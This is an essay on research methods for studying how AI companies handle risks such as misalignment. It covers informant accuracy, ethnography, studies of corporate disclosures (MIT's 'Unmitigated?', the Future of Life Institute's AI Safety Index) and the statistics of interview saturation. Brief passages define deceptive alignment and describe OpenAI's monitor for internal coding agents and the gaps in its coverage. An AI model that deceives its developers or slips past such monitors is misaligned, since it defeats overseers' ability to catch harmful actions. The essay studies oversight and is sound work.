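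Freeman, Romney and Freeman (1987), in *Cognitive Structure and Informant Accuracy*, later found that they could predict the types of error people made from what psychologists know about how memory is organised. Such errors may not cancel out across interviews. Seven engineers who share an idea of what a well-run firm does may all describe the same monitoring even if it doesn't happen, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Bernard and colleagues warn that interviewing many inaccurate people doesn't solve the problem.

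### What managers know about their own firms

Researchers often prefer to interview senior people, who should have the best overview. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives to describe their firms' current strategies. Two years later he asked them what the strategy had been at the time of the first survey, and 58% of the answers didn't match the original descriptions, which he had validated. Golden attributed this to faulty memory or to a wish to make the past look good, but we can't tell which from the mismatch alone.

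Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined Golden's study and thought his conclusion was too pessimistic. They argued that recollections are usable if the measure is reliable and valid. Reliability matters here because a strategy is hard to put into words. If executives would choose different descriptions from one week to the next, a mismatch after two years is weak evidence that they misremembered. Golden (1997), in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research*, replied that they had left out important aspects of his work and compared it with unsuitable studies.

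Whoever was right about the 58%, it would be unwise to ask a manager in 2026 how the firm's approach to AI risk has changed since 2023 and assume the answer is accurate. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same people twice and comparing their answers.

Managers can also be badly wrong about the present. Starbuck and Mezias (1996), in *Opening Pandora's Box*, found few studies that compared managers' perceptions with objective data, and those few suggested that the perceptions may be very inaccurate. They added that the research methods may be at fault. For instance, a manager and a statistical office may disagree about an industry's growth because they define the industry differently.

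Starbuck and Mezias then tried to measure the errors. According to slides headed *My own efforts to study the accuracy of perceptions*, 35% of a group of executive MBA students gave estimates within about 11% of the true value. Another 35% gave estimates that were at most a quarter of the true value, and 24% gave estimates that were 3 to 49 times the true value. Students with more job experience did no better. By 2003, when they published *Studying the Accuracy of Managers' Perceptions*, Mezias and Starbuck still knew of only a few such studies.

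At a very large firm, unnamed in the slides, between 40% and 80% of people answered "I don't know". That is probably the most useful response in the project. A manager who doesn't know whether anyone tests the firm's models for unintended aims harms a study much less by saying so than by guessing, so interviewers should make "I don't know" an easy answer to give.

### Two ways to ask about monitoring

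These studies suggest that reports of recent events are usually more reliable. In the health studies, people reported every illness from the previous week. For illnesses two weeks back, they reported 86% of those that had kept them from normal activities or sent them to a doctor, but only 48% of the rest. However, Bernard and colleagues found that recency accounted for only 6% of accuracy in their own experiments, so reports of recent events can still be inaccurate.

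People's reports also tend to be more accurate when they describe something they did themselves. In one study, children agreed with trained observers about 80% of the time on whether they were looking after another child, but less than half the time on who was looking after them. Community leaders in rural Mexico were accurate about public facts, such as when electricity arrived, but disagreed about how many local people ate eggs. Employees should likewise be more reliable on whether their firm has an AI policy than on what a neighbouring team does with its alerts.

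Specific prompts improve recall, though not by much. Among people whose last clinic visit for a chronic condition was at least four months earlier, a checklist of conditions reduced the share who failed to report the condition from 84% to 66%.

Somebody who handles alerts every day should know the usual procedure well, but may be a poor judge of how many alerts there are. In the telephone study, people who made many calls tended to report too few, while those who made very few reported too many.

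If an interviewer asks an engineer, "Do you monitor for misalignment?", the engineer has to decide whether "you" means the firm, whether a dashboard counts as monitoring, and what misalignment is. The question mentions no specific date or event for the engineer to remember. A conscientious engineer may well answer by describing what the policy requires or what a firm like this would do, as the restaurant customers did with the waiters.

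When a practice is rare, honest misunderstandings can make many of the reports of it wrong. For example, ten of 100 firms might have dedicated monitoring, and all ten might say so. If one in five of the other 90 sincerely mistakes its ordinary quality checks for such monitoring, another 18 will say yes. Only ten of the 28 firms that say yes, or 36%, would be correct. Firms that read "dedicated" too strictly could make the opposite error and say no when they do have such monitoring.

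"Describe the last alert you handled" is a better question because it is about a single, probably recent event that the engineer took part in. The interviewer can then ask what the screen showed, whom the engineer called and whether anyone changed the model afterwards. An engineer relying on a general idea of how alerts work will probably run out of details fairly soon.

But the question assumes that there was an alert. People readily described music that had never played, so it is safer to ask first whether the engineer has ever handled an alert, and when. The last alert may also have concerned an overloaded server, in which case the interviewer learns nothing about misalignment. One well-remembered alert also doesn't show how many others the team ignored. A good answer is strong evidence that somebody at the firm responds to alerts, which is the bottom rung of the ladder, but weak evidence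 of what the firm does in general.

### Watching people work

Jerolmack and Khan recommend ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time among the people under study, watching what they do and talking to them about it. At an AI company, an ethnographer could see whether engineers investigate the alerts they say they investigate, and could ask about an odd decision minutes after someone made it. This is plainly a better way to learn what people do than interviewing them.

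Observation has its own problems. People may behave differently in front of a stranger, at least at first. Jerolmack and Khan describe how Sudhir Venkatesh, who studied a public housing project, realised that much of what he had seen and heard when he first arrived was a performance. He found this out only because he stayed. Readers also have to trust the observer's notes, and this has caused a dispute. Social Science Space's *Parsing Fact and Perception in Ethnography* (2021) is by a critic whose book *Interrogating Ethnography* called for more rigour in the method. Jerolmack was among the sociologists who responded to the book.

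Rare events are a further difficulty. If a team receives a serious alert once every two months on average, and the alerts arrive independently of each other, the chance that an observer who stays for one month sees none at all is

e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61.

An interviewer could ask about the last one in ten minutes.

The main obstacle to observation is getting access. An interviewee can leave out a customer's name or an unpatched security flaw, but an observer at the next desk may see both. A company can ask to check quotations before publication, but it has no comparable way to check what a visitor has noticed. The visit also takes staff time and legal advice, and the company may worry that the visitor's notes will be used in a lawsuit. Frontier developers also have trade secrets to protect. These concerns probably help explain why so few researchers on responsible AI have watched anyone at work.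 An employee, like Lee at IBM, could get access more easily, but on the employer's terms.

Even an observer with full access might not see much. Monitoring an AI system is largely software checking other software, and the human part may be an engineer who reads a few lines on a screen and closes the window. The observer would have to ask the engineer, or look at the system's records, to find out whether that was a careful decision or a reflex.

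## The view that written records are a better guide

Outsiders can rarely see an AI company's internal records, but they can read what it publishes, such as annual reports, AI policies and safety frameworks (a developer's rules for handling dangerous capabilities). These documents don't depend on anyone's memory, and nobody has to agree to an interview. Some people therefore think they are a better guide to companies than an hour-long interview with an engineer.

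Documents have dates, so researchers can use them to trace changes that people might misremember. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, compares three successive versions of Google DeepMind's framework, all of which anyone can read. In the first, from May 2024, the company committed to pausing development or deployment in certain circumstances. In the second, it said only that its response "may involve" a pause, and the third has no such commitment.

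Researchers can also collect documents for every company on a list, whereas interviewers learn almost nothing about firms that decline to talk. Every company on a stock exchange publishes an annual report, and researchers can count it as a finding if the report never mentions a risk from AI.

Some documents also carry legal risk. US-listed companies have to describe their main risks in their annual reports, and investors can sue over misleading statements, while an engineer who exaggerates to a researcher after a promise of anonymity risks very little. But the law mostly deters false statements, and a statement that AI "may" cause problems could hardly turn out to be false.

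### Two hundred companies and 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, studied the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies. The team, at the research group MIT FutureTech, took the 100 largest companies by stock-market value on 15 December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. It then worked in five steps:

1. In January and February 2026, the researchers searched each company's website, fetched its latest annual report and had AI agents look for documents elsewhere.
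2. A language model sorted 13,999 search results by relevance, and a person decided which to keep. The team ended up with 539 documents, of which 223 were annual reports.
3. The researchers searched the documents for 165 terms, from "AI" to "reward hacking", and extracted 7,085 passages.
4. Another language model marked the passages in which a company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, taken from a catalogue that MIT maintains. A person reviewed this evidence and decided, for every company and every risk, whether the company had acknowledged it.
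5. In June 2026, the team emailed the companies and invited them to correct the record. Of the 173 emails that arrived, 16 got a reply.

The last step was a sensible precaution, but only 9% of the companies replied, so it was a weak check on the results. The other 157 may have agreed with the team's selection of documents or never opened the email.

To test the machine coding, people independently coded a random sample of 500 passages. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On whether a passage acknowledged any risk, kappa was between 0.64 and 0.88 for the model and a person, but only between 0.43 and 0.72 for two people, so the model was not the main source of disagreement. Anyone can check a document, but readers still have to interpret it, and people who read the same passage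 often disagreed about whether the company had acknowledged a risk.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 did not acknowledge a single AI risk. The published figures imply that 65 of the 100 lower-ranked companies didn't either. Each of those 65 stands for nine companies, because the team drew 100 from 900, so the estimate for the largest 1,000 is

(32 + 9 × 65) / 1,000 = 617 / 1,000 ≈ 62%,

with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 70%. This is a proper claim about frequency. The researchers defined a population, sampled from it at random and got a result for every company they drew.

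The 100 largest companies most often acknowledged discrimination (41%), the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks (35%) and fraud (29%). Only two companies acknowledged misalignment. In the earlier Delphi study, by many of the same researchers, an expert panel had rated how likely each risk was to cause severe harm by 2030. Those ratings showed no sign of a relationship with the companies' acknowledgements (rank correlation −0.16, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28).

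The study's sample also includes 61 companies of the kind the Lund researchers were interested in. They work in farming, mining, construction and manufacturing other than electronics and chemicals, and include Siemens, ABB and Caterpillar. None of them acknowledged misalignment. This fits the Lund finding, which came from a very different method. But both studies could have missed alignment work that companies call something else, such as functional safety.

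### Thirteen developers

Saeri and colleagues report in their abstract that 15% of general-purpose AI developers acknowledged misalignment and 85% acknowledged discrimination. There were 13 such developers among the 100 largest companies. Two acknowledged misalignment and eleven acknowledged discrimination, so one company more or less would change either figure by almost eight percentage points.

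The 13 are Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Tencent, Samsung, Alibaba, AMD, IBM, Salesforce and China Mobile. The team considered general-purpose AI the primary industry role of only Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are missing because the team sampled only publicly traded companies, and these three were not publicly traded at the time. The 15% therefore leaves out several of the companies that readers are most likely to think of as AI developers.

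The gap between two and eleven is still large, but it may reflect the choice of documents more than the companies' priorities. The researchers were studying how companies govern AI as a whole, so they excluded model cards, the technical reports that developers publish about individual models. One would expect the results of misalignment tests to appear in those reports. Only Alphabet and IBM acknowledged misalignment. Alibaba and Meta did not, yet the Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba's cloud business with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misalignment, and Meta told the institute that it had hired Apollo Research, a testing organisation, to look for deceptive alignment in its latest model. Deceptive alignment means that a model behaves well because it expects this to protect aims its developers would not approve of. The 15% figure therefore does not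 show that 11 of the 13 developers ignore such problems.

Companies also have a financial reason to write about discrimination. Many countries ban it in hiring and lending, so a biased system can lead to lawsuits, which matter to investors. Saeri and colleagues note that when companies choose what to report, they favour risks to their own finances over risks to everyone else.

Finally, misalignment can be hard to separate from other risks. An IBM document warns that poor training data can produce a model that does not behave "in accordance with the intended values". The team used this passage as an example of a lack of capability or robustness. That is reasonable, but another coder could have called it misalignment.

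### Naming a risk and managing it

The team counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk exists or is relevant, whether or not it described a response. This is a low bar. For Alphabet, the team's example is a single sentence from the May 2024 version of Google's safety framework, in which Google wrote that protection against misaligned AI "may require additional Framework components". In the results, that sentence counts as much as a detailed testing programme would.

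IBM is a useful case because Lee and colleagues did their interviews there. An IBM guide to the risks of AI agents lists "misaligned actions", including deceptive tactics and the inappropriate use of learned goals in new situations. The guide shows that somebody at IBM has thought carefully about the problem, but it doesn't show how IBM's product teams deal with such problems, which Lee and colleagues learned by asking.

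The researchers had also hoped to match each risk with what the company did about it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one measure to reduce AI risks, but only 68 acknowledged any risk, so at least three reported a measure without acknowledging a risk. Companies rarely gave enough detail to show which risk a measure was for. When coders tried to classify the measures, agreement was poor, with kappa between 0.24 and 0.42 for two people. The team attributed this to vague reporting and a draft classification whose categories were hard to tell apart, and published only the total.

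So the study is good evidence of which risks companies name, but weak evidence of what they do about them, or even of what they say they do. An interviewer can ask what "human oversight" means at a firm, who does it and what happened last time, while a reader of the annual report has only the phrase.

### Nine companies and a questionnaire

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to address this by sending companies questions as well as reading their documents. The summer 2026 edition of its index covers nine AI companies, including the three missing from the MIT sample, and uses 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company publications, research papers, safety benchmarks and news reports. They also emailed each company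 a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Each expert covered the areas they knew best, decided how much weight to give each indicator and awarded letter grades. The institute then averaged the grades. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. In "existential safety", which concerns preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, no company got more than a D+.

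The grades are expert opinions about evidence, not measurements. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts behind a C agreed or disagreed widely. Some indicators measure something other than safety practice. One records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. A company could reject that call and still test its models thoroughly.

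The views of the people involved matter too. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the graders are known for worrying about it. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly and leave customers to build the safety controls they need. This is a fair point about who is responsible for a control, but it doesn't explain why a company would publish no safety framework of its own.

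Taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and all five companies that answered scored higher than all four that did not, although the lowest of the five, Z.ai, scored 0.88 points and the highest of the four, Alibaba Cloud, scored 0.87. Perhaps companies with better practices are more willing to answer questions, or perhaps answering gives the graders more to reward. The Future of Life Institute admits that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it could not verify individual company claims and "must assume official reports are truthful".

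### What the companies wrote

A company survey resembles both an interview and a document. Employees describe their employer's practices, as they would to an interviewer, but in writing, under the company's name and with time to consult a lawyer. Their answers are probably more guarded than those in an anonymous interview, but they describe a named firm, and most interview studies cannot publish statements about named firms.

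Several questions were about internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its own models before or alongside their public release. The institute asked what level of safety testing companies require before many of their teams can use a new model. Z.ai replied that it has formal requirements for risks such as scheming and cyberattacks, but that these are less strict than its requirements for public release.

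OpenAI chose "other" and described how it monitors its internal coding agents, which write software for its staff. Another of its most capable models reviews the agents' work and alerts the company to actions that may go against what the user wanted or break internal security rules. The monitor receives the full conversation, including the agent's written reasoning and tool use. OpenAI wrote that the monitor runs across "all standard internal coding agent deployments".

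OpenAI's answer is much more specific than what most companies say about anything related to misalignment. A false claim would also be embarrassing, since many employees would know. The answer is therefore good evidence that the monitor exists. But the question was about testing before deployment, and OpenAI described monitoring during deployment. OpenAI also didn't say which deployments are not "standard", how often the monitor raises an alert, or how many harmful actions it misses. Somebody from outside would have to test the system to find that out.

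In a less flattering answer, which also appears to be OpenAI's, the company chose "after" when asked whether outside safety tests took place before or after broad internal deployment. The institute advises OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before such deployment. OpenAI also reported that it had no written policy requiring it to notify the authorities if a model was too dangerous to release under the company's own rules. Readers can give such answers more weight than favourable ones, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness.

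The answers about safety frameworks show how hard it is to compare what companies write about themselves.

| Company | Reported status of its safety framework |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Published and fully implemented |
| Anthropic | Published and substantially implemented |
| Meta | Published and substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | Published, implementation in progress |
| Z.ai | None published |

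The entries for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are slightly less certain than the other two, because these companies ticked an option without adding anything that identifies them.

Google DeepMind appeared to be ahead of OpenAI, which may have had more left to do or may have interpreted the question more strictly. OpenAI's framework dated from April 2025, while the latest version of Google DeepMind's came out on 17 April 2026, three days before the institute sent the survey. It would be surprising if a company had put every part of a new framework into practice so quickly, although much of this one carried over from earlier versions. Google DeepMind wrote that it had implemented everything required by the policy "and the risks we have detected", which suggests it may not have counted safeguards that are due only once a model reaches a certain level of danger. If no model has reached that level,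 a company can call its framework fully implemented without having built those safeguards.

Anthropic and Meta chose the option that came with a request to state which elements were still missing and when they expected to finish, but neither did so in its published answer. Asked about safeguards for internal use, Anthropic replied that it has a "nuanced rigorous approach" that depends on the product, the type of harm and the purpose. It didn't describe any safeguards, and an interviewer would have asked for an example.

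Documents can also contain plain mistakes. One reply in the published survey concerns changes to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model, but it appears under both OpenAI's name and Google DeepMind's. A researcher who copied OpenAI's column would have recorded a reply that OpenAI almost certainly never wrote.

### Disclosure for show

The most common objection to relying on documents is that companies may publish them instead of changing what they do, which is called symbolic disclosure. Saeri and colleagues cite studies that found companies doing this in environmental reporting, and early work that found corporate AI principles did not indicate a change in practice. The review of responsible AI research raises a similar concern.

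Whistleblowing at Meta may be an example. The Future of Life Institute considers the company's policy reasonable on paper, but reports that Meta has undermined it by enforcing an agreement that bars someone from criticising the company. If so, anyone who read only the policy would be misled about what happens to people who speak up. The institute avoided this mistake because it also looked at news reports and the company's track record.

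A careful reader can sometimes spot the problem in the document itself. xAI's risk framework sets numerical thresholds for some dangers, but the institute found no procedure connecting a breach to a decision about whether to release the model. The thresholds therefore don't commit the company to anything, even though they seem more rigorous than a general promise to be careful.

Still, disclosure sometimes changes what companies do. Saeri and colleagues report that after the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% compared with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. But outsiders can compare a company's emissions from one year to the next, and misalignment has no equivalent figure. The institute looked for published numerical limits on the risk that a company would fail to control or align its AI, and found none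 among the nine companies.

### What companies leave out

Companies can also do more than they disclose. A lawyer may advise a company not to write about a risk, because a future plaintiff could use the document to show that the company knew about it. Nobody knows how often this happens, since companies don't publish the advice. But the duty to list risks in annual reports gives American companies a reason to mention every danger they can think of, so an American company may seem more aware of AI risks than a foreign competitor that worries about them just as much. Of the 200 companies in the MIT study, 89 have their headquarters in the United States.

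Some of the most informative records are confidential. California does not publish the reports of critical safety incidents that it receives from frontier developers. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must document their safety evaluations and the reasons for important risk decisions, keep these records for at least ten years and show them to the EU's AI Office on request. Researchers could use these files to answer many questions about a company's conduct, but they can't read them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the institute that, even when outsiders test a model, the companies have the final say over what their own model documents include about the findings.

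Other practices leave no public trace because nobody thought to publish them. Saeri and colleagues accept that they probably underestimated how much companies do about AI risk. For Z.ai, for example, the institute found no public plan for monitoring internal use of the company's models. But in the survey, Z.ai reported that it keeps records of all internal use for at least 30 days, analyses every interaction for abnormal activity and monitors suspicious outputs as they appear. Nobody has verified this, and the company had an obvious interest in giving a good answer. If even part of it is true, though, a study based only on documents would have counted Z.ai among the companies that do nothing.

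## How many interviews it takes to hear what matters

Interviewers can learn about practices that a company has never published, but only if someone mentions them. To judge whether they have done enough interviews, most researchers look for saturation, the point at which new interviews add little. In the 2025 study of responsible software engineering, the researchers stopped at saturation after interviewing seven practitioners. Tests on other subjects suggest that a dozen interviews are often enough.

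But those tests only measure how soon interviewees start repeating each other. Someone who wants to know what AI companies do also needs to know the chance that a rare or embarrassing practice would have come up.

### From theories to headcounts

The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced saturation in 1967, in a book about building theories from interviews and other qualitative data. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020) trace how its meaning has changed since in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*. For Glaser and Strauss, a category in a theory was saturated when the researcher found no more data that developed it. If the category were "reasons for dropping a safety test", the researcher would choose each new interviewee for what that person might add, perhaps an engineer whose customers insist on tests, and would stop once new cases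 no longer changed the theory. Small gives Jane similar advice.

Most interview studies don't build theories this way. Researchers now use "saturation" more loosely, to mean the point at which interviews stop producing new codes or themes (many use these two terms interchangeably). They can reach that point without looking for someone likely to prove them wrong. Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, observe that this looser meaning is more about sample size than about whether the data can support a theory. Funders and ethics committees usually want a sample size before a study begins, so researchers started testing how many interviews it typically takes to reach saturation.

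### What the tests found

Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) ran the best-known test, in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, using 60 interviews with female sex workers in Ghana and Nigeria. They analysed the transcripts six at a time and tracked how many new codes each batch added. About 70% of the codes appeared in the first six interviews and about 90% in the first 12.

Later papers give the second figure as either 92% or 88%. Both probably refer to the same 100 codes, which are 92% of the 109 codes produced by 30 of the interviews and 88% of the 114 produced by all sixty.

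The paper had more than 28,000 citations by 2024, and researchers often cite it as proof that 12 interviews are enough, though Guest and colleagues warned against using 12 as a general rule. Their study had narrow aims, and their interviewees were fairly similar to each other and answered similar questions.

*Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation* (Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi, 2017) compared how many interviews it takes to hear about issues with how many it takes to understand them, using 25 interviews with patients of an HIV clinic for American veterans. The first interview produced 53% of the codes (labels for the issues raised), and the first nine produced 91%. Fully understanding the issues took between 16 and 24 interviews, and even 25 were too few for some of the rarer and more abstract ones. Similarly, a researcher studying an AI company might hear from the second engineer that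 people ignore alerts, but need another dozen interviews to learn that one team ignores them because most are false alarms and another because nobody knows who is responsible for them.

Hennink and Kaiser reviewed 16 such tests on interview data and found that most reached saturation after nine to 17 interviews, with an average of 12 or 13. They consider this strong evidence against the common complaint that qualitative samples are too small, but caution that the numbers may not apply to other kinds of study. Of the 22 datasets in their review, which included some focus groups, 18 came from homogeneous groups, such as patients with the same disease, and nearly all the research was about health. Only three of the interview datasets came from mixed groups, too few to show how much variety matters. Engineers who work on different kinds of machine for different employers are probably less alike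 than the patients of one clinic.

Squire, Giombi and colleagues got somewhat higher numbers in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (2024). They re-examined five studies for the US Food and Drug Administration, each with 30 to 70 online interviews of patients or doctors. It took 15 to 23 interviews to find 90% of the codes, and the last new code came up in the final interview or shortly before it. Saturation came sooner when the questions were more structured and the researchers had set most of the codes in advance.

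One of the five studies combined patients with two very different conditions. The researchers had not planned for 69% of the codes that first appeared late in that study, compared with at most 27% in the others. This is only one study, but the result fits the idea that interviews with varied groups keep turning up unexpected codes for longer.

All these tests measure progress against the themes found in the full set of interviews, so a subject that none of the sixty women mentioned would not have counted as missing.

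Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, avoided this problem by inventing the populations. A computer generated 1,100 of them, each with 5,000 sources of information (such as potential interviewees) and up to 101 codes spread among those sources. Since the program had placed every code, it could check whether a sample had found them all. It sampled each population in three ways, 500 times each:

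- at random;
- at random, but keeping only sources that added at least one new code ("minimal information");
- by always picking a source that added as many new codes as possible ("maximal information").

When codes were rare, random sampling could take thousands of sources to find every code in 95% of attempts. The minimal-information method needed about 50 at most, and the maximal-information method about 20. The number of sources needed depended more on how common the codes were than on how many there were.

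Van Rijnsoever recommends the minimal-information approach, and the result supports choosing interviewees carefully. But the program did not count sources that added nothing. A real researcher can screen people with a short call, but often learns that an interview adds nothing only after doing it. The maximal approach is even less realistic, because it assumes the researcher already knows almost exactly who knows what.

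### A rule for when to stop

In their 2020 paper, Guest and colleagues designed a procedure that researchers could use during a study. The researcher chooses three values. The base size is the number of early interviews used as the basis for comparison, the run length is the number of later interviews to examine together, and the threshold is how little new information counts as almost none.

In this invented example, a researcher interviews engineers at pump manufacturers about how they monitor AI and uses a base of four interviews, a run of two and a threshold of 5%.

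| Interview | New themes | New themes in the latest run | Share of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | | |
| 2 | 6 | | |
| 3 | 4 | | |
| 4 | 3 | | |
| 5 | 2 | | |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 12% |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 4% |

1. The first four interviews produce 12 + 6 + 4 + 3 = 25 different themes. This is the base.
2. Interviews 5 and 6 add three themes between them, and 3/25 = 12%. This is above the threshold, so the researcher continues.
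3. The run moves along by one. Interviews 6 and 7 add one theme, and 1/25 = 4%, so the researcher can stop.

The researcher would report saturation at interview "5+2", meaning that saturation came at the fifth interview and two more confirmed it. So a study with only seven interviews can pass. A stricter researcher could require a run with no new themes, which would take at least one more interview.

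Now suppose the researcher does an eighth interview, with someone who makes surgical robots, and hears five new themes. The latest run then adds 5/25 = 20%, and the study is no longer saturated. The researcher could not have predicted this from the first seven interviews.

The paper's own tests show a similar weakness. Guest and colleagues took three real sets of interviews, drew 10,000 random resamples from each and applied the rule. For African American men in the south-eastern United States, and for mothers in the same region, the rule typically indicated saturation after six interviews, which had produced nearly 80% of the themes in the full dataset. The third dataset, from women in Kenya and South Africa, was more varied. The rule led to more interviews in this group, but still too few. It typically indicated saturation after eight or nine, with only 62% to 64% of the themes found. Requiring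 two interviews in a row with nothing new typically raised this to just 69%.

The authors accept that researchers can't know what they would have heard in more interviews. Their procedure still improves on announcing saturation, because readers can see the researchers' choices and disagree with them.

### The chance that a theme comes up

A short calculation shows what a small study is likely to miss. Suppose a share p of all the people a researcher could interview would mention a certain theme. The chance that one randomly chosen person does not mention it is 1 − p. If the interviews are independent of each other, the chance that none of n people mention it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one does is therefore

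1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of people who would mention the theme | Chance of hearing it in 7 interviews | Interviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 92% | 9 |
| 10% | 52% | 29 |
| 5% | 30% | 59 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for n, which gives n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p), where P is the chance the researcher wants of hearing the theme at least once. Ray Galvin published this version in a 2015 paper on research into energy use in buildings. Andi Fugard and Henry Potts worked out how many interviews it takes to hear a theme more than once. For a theme that 10% of people would mention, 29 interviews give a 95% chance of hearing it at least once but only an 80% chance of hearing it at least twice.

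These figures are compatible with the early saturation in the tests. The first few interviews pick up the common themes, and later ones add rare themes one at a time, so new themes soon appear less often. But hearing all the rare themes takes far more interviews. Suppose there are ten unrelated themes, each of which one person in ten would mention. Seven interviews will turn up about five of them on average, and the chance of hearing all ten is 0.52¹⁰, or less than 0.2%.

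Several methodologists object to using such formulas to plan a study. Hennink and Kaiser warn of a "misleading veil of scientific authenticity", because the formulas usually assume a random sample and a known p, while most interviewers choose people deliberately and don't know in advance what they will hear. Sim, Saunders and colleagues argue that every common way of fixing the sample size in advance, including rules of thumb and numbers from earlier tests, rests on questionable assumptions.

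They are right that the formula can't tell a researcher how many interviews to plan. A researcher who seeks out people who run safety tests will hear about such tests more often than the formula predicts. Interviewing seven colleagues who attend the same meetings may be little better than interviewing one of them. But the formula is useful to readers who want to know how much to make of silence. If seven randomly chosen people all fail to mention a practice, the share of people who would mention it could still be as high as

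1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 35%

before so much silence became a one-in-20 coincidence.

### People who know but don't say

So far, p has been the share of people who would mention something, which may be much smaller than the share who know about it. Van Rijnsoever notes that the chance of finding a code depends on whether the source has the information, whether the source is willing and able to reveal it, and whether the researcher recognises it. So p can stand for the share of people who know about something, and a second number, d for candour, for the chance that a person who knows about it will mention it. Each interview then has a chance of pd, and the formula becomes

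1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ.

Suppose 30% of a company's engineers know that it released a model despite a failed safety test, but only one in five of them would tell an interviewer, perhaps because the others have signed confidentiality agreements. Then p = 0.3, d = 0.2 and pd = 0.06. Seven interviews have a 35% chance of revealing the release, compared with 92% if everyone were candid. With 25 interviews the chance is 79%, and it takes 49 to reach 95%.

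The value of d is only an illustration, but the comparison suggests that researchers should put their effort into winning people's trust. If that raised d from 0.2 to 0.6, seven interviews would give them a 75% chance of hearing the story, almost as good as 25 interviews at 0.2, whereas if d stayed at zero, they wouldn't hear it however many interviews they did.

Low candour can also make a study look finished early. Suppose the company has briefed its engineers and they all make the same eight points about safety. The first interview produces eight themes and the next five add none. With a base of four and a run of two, the researcher can report saturation at the strictest threshold after six interviews. The chance that nobody has mentioned the failed test by then is 0.94⁶, or about 69%.

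In this case, saturation shows only that the interviewees are giving the same answers. The engineers may be lying or have been briefed, but they may also have taken the same training course or share the same mistaken assumptions. In the 2006 study, the sixty women discussed why people give researchers flattering accounts of their reproductive health, but counting codes could not show how candid the women themselves were.

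Van Rijnsoever sees repetition as a safeguard, since sources sometimes give false information. When almost every code has come up several times, the researcher should critically examine one that has come up only once, although it may simply be rare. This advice is good when people make different mistakes but risky when they share an official line. In the example, the chance that two or more of the seven engineers mention the failed test is about 6%. A researcher who dropped every theme with a single source would almost certainly leave out the failed test.

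Poor interviewing has a similar effect. In *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024) cite a study by Weller and colleagues of interviews in which people list everything they can think of on a subject. Interviewers who asked plenty of follow-up questions got more themes from fewer people. Those who asked few could reach saturation quickly and wrongly conclude that they had heard enough. An interviewer who accepts "we have human oversight" without asking more may hear the same answer in seven interviews and not learn what the oversight involves.

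### Whether themes are there to find

Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, make a more basic objection. These two psychologists, who developed a widely used form of thematic analysis, argue that analysts create themes by interpreting what people said rather than finding them already present in the transcripts. In their method, the analyst may split, merge or abandon codes along the way. Rereading the same interviews can therefore produce a new theme, and a lack of new themes may just mean the analyst has stopped looking.

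Seven engineers might all say that a person watches the AI system's output. An analyst who labels this "human oversight" will hear nothing new on the subject after the first interview. Another analyst reading the same transcripts might notice that each engineer thinks a different department does the watching, and conclude that perhaps nobody does, which would be a much more important finding.

Braun and Clarke also argue that many saturation tests made saturation easy to reach. Some used very broad codes, such as "experimentation", which covered everything from research studies to teaching hospitals. Others took their themes from the interview questions, which made saturation "virtually inevitable", because any answer to a question about privacy, for example, would fit a privacy theme.

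The evidence about broad codes is mixed. Squire and colleagues found that their broadest codes took three or four interviews longer to reach 90% than the full set did. But the point about questions is strong, and it could apply to the Lund study. If Gupta and colleagues used the headings of their three taxonomies as themes, most themes would have appeared within an interview or two, however little the engineers knew about them.

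Wutich and colleagues reply that the idea behind the guidelines on sample size is sound, and that researchers misuse them because they are incomplete. They call for more testing and for matching the number of interviews more closely to their purpose. They recommend at least nine interviews for listing themes, 24 for understanding what the themes mean, 20 to 30 or more for building a theory and 20 to 40 per site for comparing several places. They found no recommended minimum for Braun and Clarke's own method, which they say puts researchers who use it at a disadvantage with funders and reviewers. This may be true, but it isn't evidence that any particular number is correct.

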